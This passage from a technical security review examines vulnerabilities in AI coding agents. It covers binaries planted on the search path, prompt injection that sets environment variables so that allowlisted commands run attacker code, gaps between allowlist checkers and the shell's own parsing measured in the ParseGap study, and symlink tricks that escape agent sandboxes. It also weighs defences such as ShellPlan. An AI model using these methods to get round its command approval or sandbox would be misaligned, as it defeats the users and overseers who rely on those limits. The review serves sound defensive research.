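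Cursor has since fixed the editor. In an August update to *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor says the editor now finds git itself, starts it by an absolute path, and rejects any copy in the working directory or any directory above it. The company tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later. A Cursor staff member confirmed in the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)* that the lookup itself had changed. Mindgard last tested version 3.2.16, in April, so it's unclear which release first stopped the behaviour.

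The announcement covers only the desktop editor's operations, so it is unclear whether Cursor CLI still looks for npx in the workspace. GitHub, Google and OpenAI do not appear to have announced fixes for the other lookups in the table. It is safest for developers who use these tools on Windows to assume that the June findings still apply unless a harmless test of a current version shows otherwise.

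### Searches for missing programs

If an agent keeps looking for a program that isn't there, an attacker can plant one with that name instead of displacing an existing program. In *Project Pitfall*, a study for Lumia Security, Kupchik (2026) monitored a folder on a Windows machine's PATH and recorded which programs coding tools tried to start from it. Claude Code looked for gh, bun, yarn, deno and pnpm. Cursor looked for amp, agent, conda and hatch, and VS Code looked for several Python tools, including poetry and pipenv.

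If a developer has none of these installed, the search goes through every directory on the list, so a planted file works from any writable one, even the last. The tools also repeat many of these searches at each start or in the background, so a planted program would run repeatedly. A security monitor may overlook it because these tools start other programs all day.

Some of the searches come from shared code. Cursor and Google's Antigravity both derive from VS Code, and Kupchik traced the search for hatch, a Python environment manager, to VS Code's Python extension. The extension ran hatch to find out whether a project used it. In May 2026 VS Code's developers replaced that step with code that checks the project's configuration files without starting a program, and Kupchik stopped seeing the search. Kupchik doesn't know whether the disclosure prompted the change.

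The commands a model writes also trigger searches. On Kupchik's machine, Claude Code kept trying to run python3, although the installed program was called python, until Kupchik stored an instruction to use python. Because these searches depend on which commands a model tends to write, vendors can't remove them by editing their start-up code.

On a computer with one user, an attacker who can already write to the developer's PATH directories gains little new access by planting a program there. But on a shared server, one employee's account might be able to write to a common tools folder that is on everyone's PATH. A program planted in that folder would run with the permissions of each colleague whose agent called it by name, including any administrator.

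Anthropic fixed a related flaw on shared Windows machines, CVE-2026-35603. According to the vulnerability database OSV (2026), Claude Code loaded settings from a folder that didn't exist by default and that any local user could create. Someone with an ordinary account could supply settings to everyone else who started Claude Code on that computer. GitLab's advisory database lists the weakness as CWE-426 and the fixed version as 2.1.75. As with a poisoned search path, one user controls a place that another user's agent searches, though here the planted file contains settings rather than a program.

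Kupchik's reports did not lead to acknowledged fixes. Microsoft and Cursor closed the ones they received as informative. Anthropic closed the one it received as a duplicate, which suggests that someone else had reported the behaviour earlier but is little evidence of whether the company considered it a flaw.

### Whether a planted program is a vulnerability

Vendors gave two main reasons for rejecting these reports. One is that an attacker must already have compromised the system to plant a program there. OpenAI reasoned that an attacker who can remotely replace git.exe already has access to the system, and Cursor told Cymulate that findings that require a malicious binary "lack an attack vector". The other is that users are responsible for what they open. Cursor describes a "shared responsibility model" in which customers choose their repositories, prompts and tools, and the company provides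 controls to help them manage the risk.

The objection that this attack presupposes a compromise holds for a private PATH directory. Someone who can write to ~/.local/bin through the developer's account can usually run programs through it too, so the planted file helps them persist and hide more than it helps them gain access. Kupchik acknowledges this objection and answers it with the shared server and prompt injection.

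That argument doesn't apply to a program in the workspace. A repository's author has no access to the computers of the people who clone it and doesn't need to replace the installed git, because an ordinary clone copies the planted file to the developer's disk. Kalendarov and colleagues say they made this distinction in their rebuttal to OpenAI, which upheld its decision.

The argument is even weaker when an attacker uses prompt injection on an agent whose sandbox confines its writes to the workspace. If a program outside the sandbox runs a file written there, the attacker gains user-level access that the sandbox had blocked. Cymulate demonstrated a write through prompt injection in Cursor CLI, but for the Codex app it only listed prompt injection as a possible way to deliver the file.

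Other software projects have treated the same behaviour as a vulnerability. In 2020 Git Credential Manager Core, which stores passwords for git, could run a malicious git.exe from a repository during a clone that also fetched nested repositories. Its developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2020-26233. Git's graphical interface had a similar flaw on Windows, CVE-2025-46334, in which a repository could supply its own sh.exe. The Cursor editor required less user action than Git's interface, where the planted program ran only after the user chose a menu item, according to *Merge branch 'ml/replace-auto-execok'*, the commit that fixed the flaw.

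Project trust is a better argument, but only if the user decides whether to trust the project before the program runs. Copilot CLI does not meet this condition. The Cursor editor relies on a feature called Workspace Trust, which does not prompt the user by default, and Mindgard did not test the flaw with it switched on. The Hacker News noted that Cursor's answer holds only if the search for git comes after the trust check. In a follow-up article, *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Mindgard argued that shared responsibility requires a trust boundary the user can see.

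Vendors have often fixed flaws that let code run too early, however they classified them. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two ways a project could run code before the user accepted Claude Code's trust dialog, both of which Anthropic patched in version 2.0.71. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* that Cursor fixed another flaw of this kind within three days, then closed the report as informative. A bounty programme's label is therefore a poor guide to whether a product has a defect. The label can still affect users, because a closed report may produce no advisory. GitHub, for example, does not disclose findings that it rates as low severity.

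In the Datadog test, the user had already trusted the project, and Datadog doesn't present the result as a broken boundary. It advises treating the decision to trust a project like running its setup script, which is close to the vendors' own position. The researchers and vendors barely disagree about how the lookups work, but they disagree about whether a developer can make that decision well. Microsoft has described a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, and a PATH setting with an ordinary-looking wrapper is easy to miss in a quick review. All four research teams work for companies that sell security products, and the vendors have their own reasons to limit what counts as a flaw.

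### Direct fixes and what they break

Starting a program by its absolute path avoids a search when the program starts. But an agent's developers can't hard-code one path for git, because it is installed in different places on different computers. The agent has to search at some point, and the result is only as safe as the directories it searches. If it finds git in ~/.local/bin, any of the user's processes can replace that file, even if the agent then uses the absolute path.

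Cursor handles this by excluding the working directory and the directories above it. That causes few problems for git, because few people keep a copy of git inside a project, but the same rule would disrupt other programs. JavaScript projects normally keep their tools in node_modules/.bin, and Python developers often keep a project's interpreter in a virtual environment inside the workspace. An agent that refused to run anything from the workspace could not run many projects' tests.

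Even the genuine git can run an attacker's command if a repository's settings name one. NVD's *CVE-2026-45033 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes such a flaw in Copilot CLI, fixed in version 1.0.43. A malicious repository nested inside the project could carry the settings that made git run the command. This flaw is separate from Cymulate's git.exe finding, so the program lookup and the handling of repository settings both need fixes.

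An agent can also look up programs before it enters the workspace, using the PATH it had before loading any project settings, and keep their absolute paths for the rest of the session. This protects against relative entries, the current-directory search on Windows and a PATH set by the project, but not against a program already planted in a directory on the user's own PATH. It is harder for command-line agents, because developers usually start them from inside the project. Such an agent would have to move to a neutral directory for the search or exclude the current directory from it.

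Early lookup can also select the wrong version of a program. Version switchers such as mise can change PATH when a developer enters a project, so an agent that found Python beforehand would use the version from outside the project. It would also miss anything the developer installed during the session until it searched again.

A fixed PATH limited to directories that an administrator controls, such as /usr/bin and /bin, also excludes ~/.local/bin. This is reasonable for the few programs that an agent starts for itself, but it is usually too restrictive for the commands a developer wants the agent to run, because it hides the project's own tools and programs that the user installed through pip or Homebrew (a package manager for macOS). A developer whose build stops working is likely to restore the old PATH.

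On Windows, replacing PATH or bypassing the installed `git.exe` can cause more obscure failures. Git for Windows' *What is the “Git wrapper”?* explains that the distribution includes a legitimate wrapper that prepares the environment before the main program runs. Some git commands are still Unix shell scripts that expect the Unix `find` program, but Windows has an unrelated program with the same name. The order of directories in PATH determines which one the scripts run.

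On Linux, Codex also searches PATH for bubblewrap, the program that builds its sandbox. It prefers the first copy it finds outside the current working directory, which stops a repository from supplying a false copy in its top folder and lets users keep the version that came with their system. However, Codex could still choose a false copy in a writable directory elsewhere on PATH and rely on it to enforce the sandbox's limits.

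On Windows, setting the environment variable NoDefaultCurrentDirectoryInExePath turns off the current-directory search. An agent has to set it in its own environment, because setting it only for the new program comes too late to affect the search. Turning off the search can break software that depends on it. Several of Go's tests rely on Windows finding a program in the current directory, and at least one failed when a developer set the variable. Batch scripts that call a program in the same folder by its bare name can fail for the same reason.

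Until a vendor changes how its agent looks up programs, users can reduce the risk themselves. Kalendarov and colleagues advise checking a new project for files named git.exe, npx.exe, node.exe, where.exe or docker.exe before opening it. Mindgard suggests that administrators use Windows policies to block files with these names in the folders where developers keep repositories. It recommends rules based on location rather than hash, because an attacker can easily produce a file with a different hash. A list of filenames is less useful against the PATH attack that Datadog Security Labs describes, because the wrapper can be a short script in any directory. Datadog recommends watching for agents that start git, Python, Node.js or a shell from inside the workspace, especially before the first prompt. Legitimate projects do this too, so alerts must consider the program's full path, parent process,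 environment and start time.

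## Command allowlists and the environment that approved commands inherit

A poisoned search path can make an approved command name run the wrong program. Even the right program can do something the user didn't approve, because programs also take settings from environment variables, configuration files and the directory they start in. An allowlist checks the text of a command, which doesn't include most of these settings.

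### How an allowlist decides

When the model requests a command, a component of the agent program called the checker parses the command string into individual commands, compares them with the user's rules, and decides whether to run them, ask or refuse. If it decides to run them, the agent usually passes the original string to a shell, which parses it again. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, calls this design a parse-then-shell gate and defines its decision on a string s as

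δ(s) = rules(parse(s)) ∈ {allow, ask, deny}.

In Claude Code, a user can allow every command that begins with "npm test". The program splits commands joined by operators such as && and requires every part to be allowed. It ignores certain wrappers, such as timeout, which stops a command after a set time, so "timeout 30 npm test" matches the same rule. Anthropic warns that a rule for "devbox run", which starts a program inside a project's development environment, allows any command that follows those words, including one that deletes files.

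Codex compares a command's list of arguments with the prefix in a rule. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, it splits a script into separate commands only if the script is a simple chain of commands made up of plain words. If the script contains a variable, a redirection or a wildcard, Codex treats it as one call to the shell, so a rule that allows "git add" doesn't match.

### What the decision leaves out

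Li writes the effects of a command s as Eff(s, σ), where σ is the state in which the shell runs it: the workspace, the files outside it and the inherited environment variables. The decision δ(s) to allow or reject the command depends only on its text and the rules, so the same command can pass the check twice and have different effects if σ has changed.

A harmless example is the command "date", which prints the local time. If the terminal has set the variable TZ to Asia/Tokyo, "date" prints the time in Tokyo. The command text and the checker's decision are the same whether or not TZ is set.

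Other variables can make a program run code. PAGER names the program that Git uses to display long output. Some variables point to a configuration file, and others add options every time a program runs. Developers set all of these for ordinary reasons, so their presence isn't suspicious in itself.

An approved git command can also run programs named in Git's configuration files, which Git reads from both the repository and the user's home directory. The working directory determines which repository Git reads, so Claude Code asks for approval when a single command changes to another directory and then runs git, even if it would allow each part separately.

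Claude Code also asks for approval when a command sets certain variables, such as PATH or IFS, which controls how the shell splits text into words. An allow rule still matches a command that starts by setting a variable Anthropic considers safe, such as NODE_ENV, but not one that starts by setting any other variable. These checks cover changes made in the command text, not values already in the environment when the developer started the agent.

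How long a change lasts depends on the product. Claude Code discards variables after each command, but Anthropic says a directory change within the project carries over to later commands in the main session. Some other agents keep variables as well.

### The Cursor flaw, CVE-2026-22708

Cursor was such an agent. Lisichkin (2026) described the flaw in *The Agent Security Paradox*, written for the security company Pillar Security and published on 14 January 2026. The flaw involved shell built-ins, which are commands the shell runs itself instead of starting a program from disk. Cursor used a server to check whether each command was an executable. The server treated the built-ins that set variables as safe, so Cursor ran them without asking, even if the user's allowlist was empty.

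In the first step of the attack, a prompt injection led the agent to set an environment variable. In the second, the agent ran an ordinary Git or Python command, and the variable caused that program to start the attacker's code. The approval prompt for the second command showed its text accurately, but no prompt appeared if the command was on the allowlist.

Lisichkin based one version on 2020 research by the security company Elttam. This version combined several environment variables so that running any Python script ran the attacker's code. The technique previously had limited use because someone who could set those variables on a developer's machine usually had simpler ways to run code. Prompt injection lets an outsider set them through the agent.

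Some variants needed no second command because Cursor did not properly check everything that could accompany a shell built-in on the same line. An attacker could use this gap to run code immediately or write to ~/.zshrc. In one demonstration, Lisichkin replaced that file with a version that set the harmful variables in every new terminal.

NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* lists Cursor versions before 2.3 as affected when the agent ran in Auto-Run mode with the allowlist enabled. Pillar reported the flaw on 11 August 2025. Cursor acknowledged it that month, called it a "systemic issue" in September, and released the fix in January. Cursor now requires approval for any command that its server can't classify.

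GitHub scored the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and rated the attack as complex to carry out. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22708*, a Croatian version of the record, lists a score of 9.8, which is based on an older edition of the scoring system and a rating of the attack as simple. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation on the day of disclosure, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026).

Cursor had already fixed two allowlist flaws that came from misreading the command text. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) describes a flaw in versions before 1.3 that let a command nested inside another avoid the check. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) reports a similar problem with a different shell feature, which affected versions from 1.3.4 until 2.0. A better parser can find a hidden command, but the Git command in the two-step attack contained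 nothing hidden, so Cursor had to stop the earlier step that set the variable.

In October 2025, Cursor's *Agent Security* page described the allowlist as a best-effort system that the company did not consider a security control. Cursor now describes all its run modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". It still fixed the flaw, which received a public advisory, unlike many of the planted-program reports that vendors closed.

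Cursor also still uses the allowlist. In Auto-review, the mode that Cursor's *Run Modes* has recommended since May 2026, a second model reviews commands that can't run in the sandbox. Allowlisted commands run immediately, without that review.

Lisichkin argues that vendors should abandon allowlists and let agents run any command in an isolated environment. Docker, which sells such environments, acknowledges that a changed environment variable would still make an approved command run the attacker's code there. Isolation only limits what that code can reach.

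### Trying to list the dangerous variables

An agent can also block variables known to be dangerous. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, did this for variables that arrive with a request to run a command, but advisories from early 2026 show that it missed many.

OSV's *OpenClaw has system.run shell-wrapper env injection via SHELLOPTS/PS4 can bypass allowlist intent* (2026) describes two environment variables that made the shell run code before it reached the allowlisted command. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.2.22. OSV's *OpenClaw's `system.run` env override filtering allowed dangerous helper-command pivots* describes the next gap, which involved variables that choose Git's connection program, a text editor or a pager, or that load settings for Git and npm. The maintainers closed it in version 2026.3.7.

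According to Averlon's *GHSA-j7p2-qcwm-94v4*, version 2026.3.22 then dealt with variables that could make a package manager download from an attacker's server. In April, GitLab's *GHSA-7437-7hg8-frrw* (2026) added variables used by the version-control program Mercurial and by build tools for Rust and other languages.

A blocklist like this can't stay complete for long, because each new tool on a developer's machine may read its own environment variables. A list of permitted variables is safer because it drops any that nobody has considered, but it can break builds that need them.

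### What ParseGap found in eight agents

Li counted 171 advisories about bypassed command approval from July 2025 to October 2026. OpenClaw accounts for 113 of them, and ten mainstream agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, account for the other 58. These totals don't show which products are safer, because they also depend on how closely researchers examined each product and how readily its maintainers published advisories.

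ParseGap, a November 2026 preprint, tests vendors' unmodified checkers. Li's test system gives each command to a checker and separately runs it with Bash in an isolated container, recording which programs start and which files change. It counts a violation when the checker allows a command whose observed effects break the policy. It excludes attacks that have no forbidden effect in Bash, so a malformed attack can't improve a checker's score.

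One set of 55 cases used only inspection tools that the user had allowed under a read-only policy. Each case relied on a documented feature that writes a file or starts another program. For example, uniq, which removes repeated lines, writes its output to a second filename if given one. A rule that allows uniq by name also allows that write unless the checker interprets the program's arguments.

The table shows how many of these cases each checker allowed, and how often it asked about harmless commands in a separate test.

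| Agent | Forbidden cases allowed, out of 55 | Harmless read-only commands needing approval, out of 161 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 9 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 28 |
| Codex | 39 | 37 |
| Gemini CLI | 41 | 6 |
| OpenCode | 41 | 4 |
| Roo Code | 41 | 4 |
| Cline | 44 | 0 |
| Qwen Code | 47 | 3 |

Codex asked about harmless commands most often but still allowed 39 of the 55 forbidden cases. It is strict about shell syntax, but many of these cases need no unusual syntax. Cline never asked about the harmless commands, but its check also allowed 219 of 316 commands that were not read-only. Li chose the 55 cases because they break the policy, so the figures don't show how often such commands would come up in an agent's normal work.

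Li found 17 root causes across all the tests. Seven were differences in how the checker and Bash parsed commands, including one in a parsing library that hid a second command from both Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. Five involved program options, variables or redirections. The others were one rule that wrongly overrode another, two faults in confinement or danger classification, and two permissive defaults. Li reported the newly found flaws to vendors on 22 November 2026 and withheld the details needed to reproduce unpatched ones.

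One of the two confinement or classification faults is partly a dispute over intended behaviour. In Codex, a command that matched an allow rule ran without the operating-system sandbox, even when the user had selected read-only mode. With that sandbox in place, none of the 55 cases changed a file. OpenAI documents "allow" as running a command outside the sandbox without a prompt, and its *Running Codex safely* describes using such rules for common harmless commands. Li counts the behaviour as a defect because an allow rule cancels the user's choice of read-only mode. A developer who adds a rule only to avoid prompts could easily miss this.

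Li had two models run forbidden commands through the agents to see whether these gaps mattered in complete products. With restriction rules in place, the forbidden effect occurred in 56 of 66 trials. The prompts asked for the commands directly, so this result doesn't measure how often a prompt injection would succeed. In smaller tests with instructions hidden in a README, Roo Code produced the effect in all five trials with gpt-5.6-luna and in one of five with deepseek-v4.1-flash.

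### Compiling a command once

ShellPlan, Li's proposed remedy, removes the second parse. It translates a command into a plan that lists the programs, their arguments and any redirections, then checks the plan and runs it without a shell. It accepts only a strict subset of Bash and sends everything else to the user for approval.

ShellPlan also has rules for what each inspection tool may do. For example, it lets uniq take only one filename, because uniq would write to a second. A command may set only the variables for language, time zone and display. Before running git, ShellPlan compares the repository's settings with a list of permitted ones and does the same for any repositories nested inside it. It then expands variables and wildcards, checks the resulting arguments again, and starts each program directly.

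ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 attack cases. That total includes overlapping test sets and 2,685 automatically varied commands, so it does not represent 4,174 separate techniques. Li designed both the defence and most of the tests. Two earlier audit rounds found 14 security flaws in previous versions, so others may remain undiscovered. In the final round, 21 new working attacks all failed when the policy did not allow writes to the workspace. When it did, one attack succeeded through ln, a program that creates links and for which ShellPlan has no argument rules. The round also showed that a specially prepared directory containing symbolic links could get past ShellPlan's protection of Git's own files.

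In tests with ten models, no attack succeeded in 90 runs with ShellPlan, compared with 62 successes without a guard. But the models completed only 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan, compared with 93 without a guard. Forty of those tasks deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and nobody was available to approve blocked commands, so the models might complete more tasks with a developer present.

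The six frontier models completed 56 of their 60 harmless tasks, partly because they could often rewrite a rejected command. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40, down from 33.

In recorded sessions of real agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software repair tasks, ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps. It accepted none of the 108 read-only steps from the agent OpenHands, which began every command with cd. ShellPlan doesn't support cd because it would then have to track the working directory.

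### What ShellPlan takes on trust

Li's guarantees assume that the attacker controls only the text the agent reads and the files inside the workspace. Li trusts inherited variables, as well as settings and programs outside the workspace. A changed startup file or a program planted in the developer's own PATH directories breaks that assumption before ShellPlan receives a command.

The table applies ShellPlan's published design to attacks from the previous two sections and to the Git settings described above. Its entries are inferences from the design, because Li did not test most of these cases.

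| What an attacker changed beforehand | Expected result under ShellPlan |
|---|---|
| An alias or function in a startup file | No effect on the command, because no shell runs it |
| A variable that a startup file exports | The approved program inherits it |
| A program in the workspace, placed first on PATH | ShellPlan refuses to run it |
| A program in ~/.local/bin, outside the workspace | ShellPlan can run it under an approved name |
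| Dangerous settings in the project's repository | ShellPlan blocks the git command |
| Dangerous settings in the user's own Git configuration | ShellPlan trusts them |

ShellPlan would probably block the first step of the Cursor attack, because it does not permit commands that only set a variable. But if the attacker had already put the variable in ~/.zshrc and the developer started the agent from a new terminal, ShellPlan would pass the variable to the approved program.

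A command check also can't cover programs the agent starts on its own. Li found that Codex ran git before the model's first turn, and that git then ran, outside the sandbox, a program named in an untrusted repository's settings. The start-up lookup that Datadog exploited in Claude Code also happened before the model had issued a command to check.

Cleaning the environment separately would close part of the gap. ShellPlan normally preserves inherited variables so that programs behave as they would under Bash. But when Li connected it to Codex, each command ran under a low-privilege account in a new process with a sanitised environment. That setup could remove a planted variable, but it is separate from ShellPlan's check of the command.

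Codex users can also limit which environment variables reach commands. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting that excludes variables by name pattern or keeps only those on a list. One example uses it to control which access tokens a command receives. Keeping only a short list of variables would also remove PAGER and most of the variables in the OpenClaw advisories.

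The same example keeps PATH and HOME, which many development tools need. Checking a variable's name doesn't reveal whether its value is safe, so a poisoned PATH would pass. Programs use HOME to find the user's configuration files, including any that an attacker has changed. If the agent runs the command through a shell that reads a startup file, that file can also restore the variables the setting removed.

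## Symbolic links and file access outside the workspace

ShellPlan and similar checks apply to commands. An agent's file tools open files without a shell, so the agent program itself must check whether a path lies inside the workspace. Checking only the text of the path can give the wrong result, because the kernel may follow a symbolic link to a different file when it opens that path.

### How the kernel resolves a path

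According to the Linux man page *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel resolves a path that begins with a slash from the process's root directory and any other path from the working directory. It looks up one component at a time, so for /home/ana/app/config.json it looks up "home" in the root directory, then "ana" in /home, and so on. If a component is a symbolic link, the kernel resolves the path stored in the link and continues from there. It resolves the stored path from the root directory if that path begins with a slash, and otherwise from the directory that holds the link.

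When the last part of a path is a link, the system call determines whether the link is followed. According to CS50's *path resolution*, a copy of the same manual page, lstat describes the link itself and stat describes its target. An ordinary open also follows the link, so writing to config.json changes the target. Deleting config.json removes only the link.

In a path, ".." means the parent of the directory the kernel has reached after following any links. Suppose /home/ana/app/docs is a link to /home/ana/private/docs, and a program receives the path /home/ana/app/docs/../todo.txt. If the program simplifies the path by removing "docs/..", it gets /home/ana/app/todo.txt. The kernel follows the docs link first and opens /home/ana/private/todo.txt.

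### Testing the string and testing the canonical path

Suppose the workspace is /home/ana/app and its config.json is a symbolic link to /home/ana/notes.txt. The developer asks the agent to add a setting to config.json. A string test checks only whether the requested path begins with the workspace's path. It does, so the agent writes to notes.txt. A canonical test first resolves the path to the file's real location, usually with a function called realpath. That location, /home/ana/notes.txt, is outside the workspace, so the test blocks the write.

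The comparison itself can also go wrong. The path /home/ana/app-old/keys.txt begins with the characters "/home/ana/app", although app-old is a separate directory. For a canonical workspace path W and a canonical file path p, the correct rule is

inside(p, W) = (p = W) ∨ (p begins with W followed by "/").

The table applies three versions of the test to the same workspace.

| Requested path | File that the kernel opens | Plain prefix test on the string | Prefix test with "/" on the string | Prefix test with "/" on the canonical path |
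|---|---|---|---|---|
| /home/ana/app/main.py | The same path | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| /home/ana/app-old/keys.txt | The same path | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| /home/ana/app/config.json | /home/ana/notes.txt | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| /home/ana/app/docs/plan.txt | /home/ana/private/docs/plan.txt | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

The agent also has to resolve the workspace's own path. On macOS, /tmp is a link to /private/tmp, so a project opened as /tmp/demo holds files whose canonical paths begin with /private/tmp/demo. If the agent compared those paths with the unresolved /tmp/demo, it would refuse access to every file in the project.

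Anthropic's Filesystem server, an MCP server that gives a model access to chosen directories, used the plain prefix test. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's account for Cymulate, describes finding this flaw, CVE-2025-53110, in March 2025. A second researcher found it independently, and Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* gives a harmless example in which permission for /mnt/finance/data also gave access to /mnt/finance/data-archived. The flaw reached only neighbouring paths whose names began with the allowed directory's name, so on its own it would not have exposed ~/.ssh from a project directory. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) nevertheless rates it high severity, at 7.3 out of 10.

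### When the canonical path cannot be found

The Filesystem server tried to resolve links, but a second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, defeated the check. File tools have to create new files, and realpath fails when a file does not exist yet, so the server handled that failure by checking the parent directory instead. The code for refusing a link was in the same block as the call to realpath, so the handler for missing files also caught the server's own "access denied" error. In Ana's project, the server would have found that config.json led to notes.txt and raised the error. The handler would then have checked config.json's parent, /home/ana/app, which was an allowed directory, and approved the request.

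GCVE's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), a record in a public vulnerability database, classifies the flaw as CWE-59, "Improper Link Resolution Before File Access". CWE-59 covers links of any kind, while the narrower CWE-61 covers Unix symbolic links. Anthropic released fixes for both server flaws on 1 July 2025, three months after Beber reported them. GCVE lists the fixed versions as 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01, whereas OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) lists 0.6.3 and 2025.7.1. According to both records, versions 2025.7.1 and later include the fix.

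Cursor made a similar mistake with symbolic links. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-50549, which is one of two that Ravia found in the editor while working for the network security company Cato Networks. Before writing a file, Cursor's agent resolved the path to confirm that it stayed inside the workspace. If the path could not be resolved, the agent used the original path and wrote without approval. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-50549*, this happened when the target did not exist or the path lacked read permission. An attacker could trigger the failure with a prompt injection that steered the agent into creating a link and then removing read permission.

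Ashkenazi and Tsukerman of Palo Alto Networks tested many coding agents for a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, and they report in *Bad Vibes* that most agents fell back to the original path when a symbolic link's target was missing. An attacker could then create a new file anywhere the developer's account could write. Creating a file is often enough for persistence, because many accounts have no ~/.zshenv or ~/.bash_profile until someone adds one. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, describe a related gap in Claude Code on Linux, CVE-2026-25725, in which the sandbox protected a project's settings file only if the file existed at start-up.

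A safer procedure resolves the deepest parent directory that exists, checks that it is inside the workspace, and then appends the missing components. The last component still needs its own check because it may be a link to a nonexistent file outside the workspace. Any test that follows links will report that file as missing, but an ordinary request to create it makes the kernel follow the link and create the target. A program creating a new file can use the flags O_CREAT and O_EXCL together, which make the request fail if anything already has that name, including a link. The program should refuse access on other errors, such as a missing permission.

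### Linked directories, hard links and letter case

A single linked directory exposes everything beneath it, and a recursive tool can reach files that neither the user nor the model named. Eve (2026), in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*, reports this problem in a small independent file server. The server's read tool refused a file behind a linked directory, but its search tool returned text from the same file because it checked only the directory where the search began. Eve signs as an "automated security researcher" and published one day after notifying the maintainer, so the finding has no outside confirmation, although anyone can check the explanation against the server's public code. According to Eve, Anthropic's Filesystem server now rechecks every entry as it descends.

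Another file server mistakenly checked the path before resolving symbolic links, and its read function then followed them, according to GCVE's *GHSA-77JM-6QR9-XF3J* (2026).

Even a correct check of canonical paths can't detect hard links. A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file and, unlike a symbolic link, stores no path to follow. If /home/ana/app/list.txt, inside the workspace, and /home/ana/notes.txt, outside it, are hard links to one file, realpath returns the first path unchanged and the check passes. Whether an edit to list.txt also changes notes.txt depends on how the tool saves. Writing in place changes the contents under both names, while saving a new copy and renaming it over list.txt leaves notes.txt unchanged.

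Several limits make hard links harder to use in an attack. They can't cross between file systems, and ordinary users can't create them for directories. Git stores symbolic links but not hard links, so a cloned repository can't include one. Linux usually lets users create hard links only to files they own or can both read and write, but this doesn't stop an agent from linking to the user's own files, because it runs as that user. Mounting the workspace separately in a bubblewrap sandbox helps, because Linux won't create a hard link across two mounts. A tool can also check a file's link count and ask the user about any file with more than one name, but some package managers use hard links heavily, so this check would produce many prompts.

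File protections can also fail because the default file systems on macOS and Windows ignore case when they look up a name, so Settings.json and settings.json open the same file. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found agents that protected sensitive project files by comparing the end of a path with a fixed list, so changing the capitalization bypassed the check. Windows adds further aliases, including the short names it keeps for compatibility with old DOS programs. The sensitive project files are inside the workspace, so a test that only checks whether a file's canonical path is in the workspace would accept them. They need protection because some of them specify programs for the agent or editor to run.

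Converting every path to lower case before comparing it doesn't work on a typical Linux disk, where /home/ana/App and /home/ana/app are different directories but would look the same after conversion. Resolving the path doesn't always remove differences in letter case, because the standard realpath function in Node.js, the JavaScript system that runs the Filesystem server, does not correct them.

### How a sandboxed command and a file tool combined in Claude Code

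A sandbox that confines writes to the workspace stops a command from writing to ~/.zshrc through a symbolic link, because the kernel applies the sandbox's limits to the file the link points to. The sandbox may still let the command create the link, because the link is itself a small file inside the workspace. Creating it only stores the target's path as text and doesn't touch the target.

Claude Code's file tools ran outside the sandbox. Before version 2.1.64, a sandboxed command could create a symbolic link to a place outside the workspace, and when Claude Code later wrote to a path through that link, its unsandboxed program followed the link without asking the user. GCVE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) states that neither the sandboxed command nor the unsandboxed program could write outside the workspace alone. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman likewise explain that the sandboxed process can create a link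 but can't follow it, while the file tools can follow a link but can't create one. They remark that following links wasn't a security issue before agents had sandboxes. An agent's commands already had user-level access then, so a link gave them no additional access.

The record lists the flaw under CWE-61 and CWE-22, which covers paths that escape a restricted directory. GitHub scored its severity at 7.7, counting both the conditions an attacker needs and the user's passive involvement. NVD scored it at 10.0 under an older scoring system and assumed no user involvement was necessary. The vendor wrote that reliable exploitation required getting untrusted content into the model's context, which supports the lower score. CISA recorded no exploitation at publication in April 2026.

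A vendor can break this combination by stopping sandboxed commands from creating such links or by stopping the file tools from following them. Only the second approach also covers links that arrive with a cloned repository, because no sandboxed command has to create them.

### Limits built from a path the attacker chose

A correct path check does not protect files if an attacker can change which directories are allowed. The other DuneSlide flaw, CVE-2026-50548, made this possible without a symbolic link. Cursor's sandbox let each command write to its working directory, normally the project's top folder. However, the tool for running commands had an optional parameter for setting a different working directory, and Cursor added whatever the model supplied to the list of writable directories. A prompt injection could make the model supply a sensitive directory, and the operating system, which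 enforced the list, would then let the command write there.

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found a version of the same problem that used a symbolic link. Claude Code's sandbox software built new rules for each command and resolved the permitted paths when it built them. One of these paths was in a temporary directory where an attacker could plant a link to the root directory. Once the software resolved that link, the rules for the next command allowed writes everywhere. Resolving a requested path protects the sandbox's boundary, but an attacker who can replace a permitted path can extend that boundary when the software resolves it.

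Ravia reported both Cursor flaws on 19 February 2026. Cursor rejected the reports four days later because its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers, then reopened them after Ravia wrote to its security team. Version 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed both flaws, although Cursor did not confirm the fix for the symbolic link flaw until June. NVD's *CVE-2026-50548* lists a severity of 9.3 for the working-directory flaw. Through either flaw, an attacker could overwrite the helper program that sets up Cursor's sandbox, and later commands would run without the sandbox.

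### Reads, writes and the results for eight agents

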